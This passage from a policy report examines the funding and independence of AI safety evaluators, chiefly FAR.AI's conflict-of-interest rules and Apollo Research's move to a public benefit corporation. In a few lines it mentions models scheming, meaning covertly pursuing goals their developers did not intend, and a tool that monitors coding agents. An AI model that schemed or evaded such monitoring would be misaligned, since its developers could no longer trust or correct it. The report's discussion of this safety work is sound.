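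The same policy lets FAR.AI sign non-disclosure agreements and give clients ownership of what it makes for them, so it could build private tests for the Commission. It might, for example, publish a paper on how to measure whether a test question is too easy, without printing any of the questions.

Secrecy does less harm than it seems in work on chemical and biological weapons, because a responsible group would not publish the questions that best separate a dangerous model from a harmless one, even if a foundation had paid for them. It does more harm in work on manipulation or discrimination, where outside researchers need to see the method to judge whether the result is fair. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for Algorithm Audit, which works on sociotechnical risks under Lot 5, than for SecureBio.

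Rethink Priorities has not published equivalent rules for its AISI work. Its position is probably weaker, because AISI wanted private tests and Rethink Priorities had no public record in cyber security to rely on.

### Freedom to criticise the buyer

FAR.AI's rules protect it mainly against influence from AI companies. It limits income from for-profit developers, including charities that act on their behalf, to 10 per cent of its annual revenue. The limit would have been $2.4 million on its 2024 income, more than five times what it earned from customers that year. It also promises never to sign an agreement that would jeopardise its freedom to comment on publicly available models. FAR.AI does not state whether grants from the AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum supports, count towards the limit.

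There is no such limit for governments. FAR.AI offers discounts to public bodies, and may work for them free when it has time and the work serves its mission. This makes sense for a charity that wants regulators to have good tests, but it means that donors subsidise the discounted contracts.

The policy also does not cover criticism of a regulator. Suppose FAR.AI found that a popular chatbot gave dangerous laboratory advice, and the AI Office had known for six months but taken no action. FAR.AI could still warn the public about the chatbot, but its contract might not let it disclose that the Office had known. Even if the contract allowed this, FAR.AI might stay quiet to protect its chances of winning another.

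A limit of 10 per cent on income from any one government would reduce the temptation to stay quiet. But the invented group with €2 million of donations could then accept a contract of only about €222,000 a year, and would have to turn down the one worth €600,000. A stricter limit would give a group more independence but less of the scale that makes contracts attractive.

No dispute of this kind between a safety organisation and AISI or the AI Office seems to have become public. The contractors may have had nothing to complain about, or they may raise complaints in private, as the research on other nonprofits suggests they might. The groups could partly address this before signing by negotiating a clause that leaves them free to comment on the buyer's published decisions.

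### Whether governments change their priorities together

A second government customer protects a group only if the two governments do not drop the same subject at the same time. The record so far is mildly encouraging, since the Commission went ahead with work on bias after AISI had dropped it. SaferAI has worked for both, so it would still have the Commission as a customer if the UK's priorities changed.

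The two buyers could still both start to favour domestic suppliers. The Commission wants more evaluators based in the EU, and British officials increasingly describe AI testing as a matter of national security. If both bought only from domestic organisations, FAR.AI would lose both markets. Rethink Priorities signed its largest AISI contract through a British company, which would help it with AISI but not with the Commission.

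Donors may be more closely linked than governments are. FAR.AI named five principal supporters for 2025: Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the AI Safety Fund and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American think tank. It argued that this variety would help it withstand changes in the funding climate. But two of the five now rely heavily on Dustin Moskovitz's money. Even a small government contract is useful to such a group because the money comes from outside this circle of donors.

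### Apollo Research's other route

Apollo Research found a different way to depend less on philanthropy. In January 2026 it announced that it would leave its fiscal sponsor and become a public benefit corporation, a company that can have investors but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

#### Why it changed

Apollo Research gave three connected reasons. Demand for its research and evaluations was growing quickly, and it thought a nonprofit would struggle to meet it at scale. It believed safety research and tools were far behind what the risks required. It also expected the safety of advanced AI to become a large market, and wanted to help shape it.

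The American investment firm 50Y led Apollo's first round of funding, which had more willing investors than it needed. Other investors included Macroscopic Ventures, which also makes AI safety grants. Apollo did not publish the amount raised. It still expects philanthropy to pay for part of its governance work and research.

Apollo's donors had paid for much of what the company took from the nonprofit. To avoid giving this away to investors, the company hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted, and bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Apollo said it had told foundations since 2023 that it might become a company. Rethink Priorities, Apollo's sponsor, still held $1.9 million for it at the end of 2024. Apollo had not decided what would happen to the nonprofit, but wanted it to spend its remaining money on the original mission, for example on the science of evaluations.

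#### Its customers

Apollo Research's main customers are the companies whose models it tests. Apollo reports in *About Apollo* that it ran evaluations for all the major AI companies in 2025. It tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in 2024, and later worked with OpenAI on ways to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

Apollo also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents and catches dangerous behaviour. It planned to start with companies that build or use the most advanced agents, then adapt its tools for a wider market. It advises governments too, but does not state whether they pay.

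Working for AI companies gives Apollo access to unreleased models and a market that could grow much faster than public budgets. But an AI company is also the buyer most likely to lose money if an evaluator publishes bad results. If an organisation worries that a contract with a regulator might silence it, it has more reason to worry about a contract with the company it is testing.

#### Its rules on conflicts of interest

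Apollo's main safeguard is to reserve the third seat on its board, and the sixth once the board grows to that size, for "mission directors" who are independent of the company and its funders. These directors are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts about advanced AI. Apollo said it was still working on further safeguards.

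The announcement does not include a limit on income from any one AI company or a general right to publish results. Apollo probably could not meet FAR.AI's 10 per cent limit, because it would need €9 million from other sources for every €1 million it earned from AI companies.

Apollo's two lines of business could also bias its judgement in opposite directions. A developer that pays for an evaluation may prefer a reassuring result, while a company that sells monitoring tools benefits when customers worry about their agents. There is no evidence that either incentive has influenced Apollo's findings, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, told the US Senate in autumn 2026 that the tools for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. But if Apollo's commercial interests conflicted with its mission, Kokotajlo would have one of the three board votes.
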